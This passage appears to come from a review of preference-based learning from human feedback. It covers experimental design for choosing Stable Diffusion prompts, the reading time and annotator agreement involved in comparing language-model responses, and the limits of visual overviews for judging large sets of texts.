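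1. The system starts with a basic prompt, such as "A photo of a gate", and a vocabulary of words and phrases that describe a style.
2. It computes four *exploration policies*. Each one extends the prompt in six steps by adding a phrase at a time.
3. At every step, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws an image from each of the four unfinished prompts, and the user picks the one she likes best.
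4. The system describes each prompt with CLIP, a model that gives texts and images comparable lists of numbers, and estimates how much weight the user gives to each number.

With 1,000 phrases and six steps, there are $10^{18}$ possible prompts, too many to search. ED-PBRL instead calculates how often each policy should use each phrase at each step, which takes about 24,000 numbers. In the version with a fixed vocabulary, the search is guaranteed to approach the best solution.

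The system plans all its questions in advance, before it knows anything about the user, so it assumes that she is equally likely to pick any of the four images. If $\phi_q$ is the list of features for option $q$ and $\mu$ is the average of the four lists, the information from one choice is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{q=1}^{4}\phi_q\phi_q^\top - \mu\mu^\top$$

This measures how far the four options spread out, and in which directions. With two options it reduces to $0.25\,xx^\top$, the Fisher information of a toss-up in the example about detail and warmth. If the system plans its questions in advance, the user doesn't have to wait while it chooses each one, but it can't avoid questions whose answers have become obvious. Schacht and colleagues describe a version that updates its plan between batches.

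They tested the method with 10 to 50 rounds of six choices, or 60 to 300 choices. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, played the user. It received a description of one of ten styles, such as futuristic or watercolour, and picked the image that matched the description best. The learned weights predicted about 60% of the model's choices in new rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy hardly changed with fewer rounds, whereas random exploration did worse.

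In a second test, the simulated user's taste was the CLIP embedding of one sentence about warm colours and bright sunshine. ED-PBRL recovered it with fewer questions than random exploration, but the test favours the method, which assumes that taste is built from CLIP features. No people took part in either test. A real person may like watercolours of landscapes but dislike watercolours of faces. She would also have to look at 240 images even in the shortest version.

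Images do suit best-of-four choices well, because a person can take in all four at a glance.

### The time it takes to read

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) paid people 25 cents per comparison of two responses and estimated that each would usually take no more than a minute. At a minute each, its planned 20,000 comparisons would take 333 hours, compared with 22 hours at the four seconds people needed to compare a pair of robot clips.

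Longer answers take more time to compare. At 250 words a minute, a person needs four minutes to read two 500-word answers, before checking anything. In *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web, people had to read each answer and its references, then rate the answer for coherence and unsupported claims.

The experiments by Shen, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues count labels but not reading time. Choosing pairs by information per second would account for that time, but it would favour short answers. The system would then learn little about what makes an essay good unless it set aside some of the person's time for long answers.

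People who read carefully can still disagree about which response is best. In Ziegler and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used four responses per question, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired workers 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on the sentiment of a passage. Many of the responses were similar, with no clear best one. Two of Banerjee and colleagues' researchers, who had only two responses to choose from, agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons and 60% of 50 summary comparisons.

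Some comparisons also need an expert. Most people can tell which of two answers about a medicine is friendlier, but it may take a pharmacist to tell which is safer. The 2026 statistical review therefore treats selection as a choice of both the comparison and the annotator. Suppose a pharmacist's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a layperson's choices respond only half as strongly to differences in quality. When the two answers are equally good, the layperson's choice has a quarter of the Fisher information, so four laypeople's choices provide as much information as one pharmacist's. But asking more laypeople won't help if they are all fooled by the same confident, wrong answer.

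### Looking over thousands of texts

The maps and trees that give people an overview of robot behaviour depend on people being able to view each behaviour quickly. A person can watch 200 short clips in five minutes, but 200 responses of 300 words each would take four hours to read. The ring-shaped tree was already close to its limit at 200 behaviours, and a language model can produce thousands of responses in a day. Melikidze and colleagues leave an interface for human annotators to future work.

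A map of texts could still place similar responses together, using embeddings like those CLIP produces for images. The person would need short labels for the clusters to navigate it, such as "polite refusals" or "step-by-step answers". If a language model writes those labels, it also determines which differences she notices.

Judging a whole cluster at once is riskier with text than with movement. Two clips of Walker in nearly the same poses usually have similar value, but two answers about a medicine can be identical except for the dose. Those answers would appear side by side on the map, even though one is correct and the other could be fatal.
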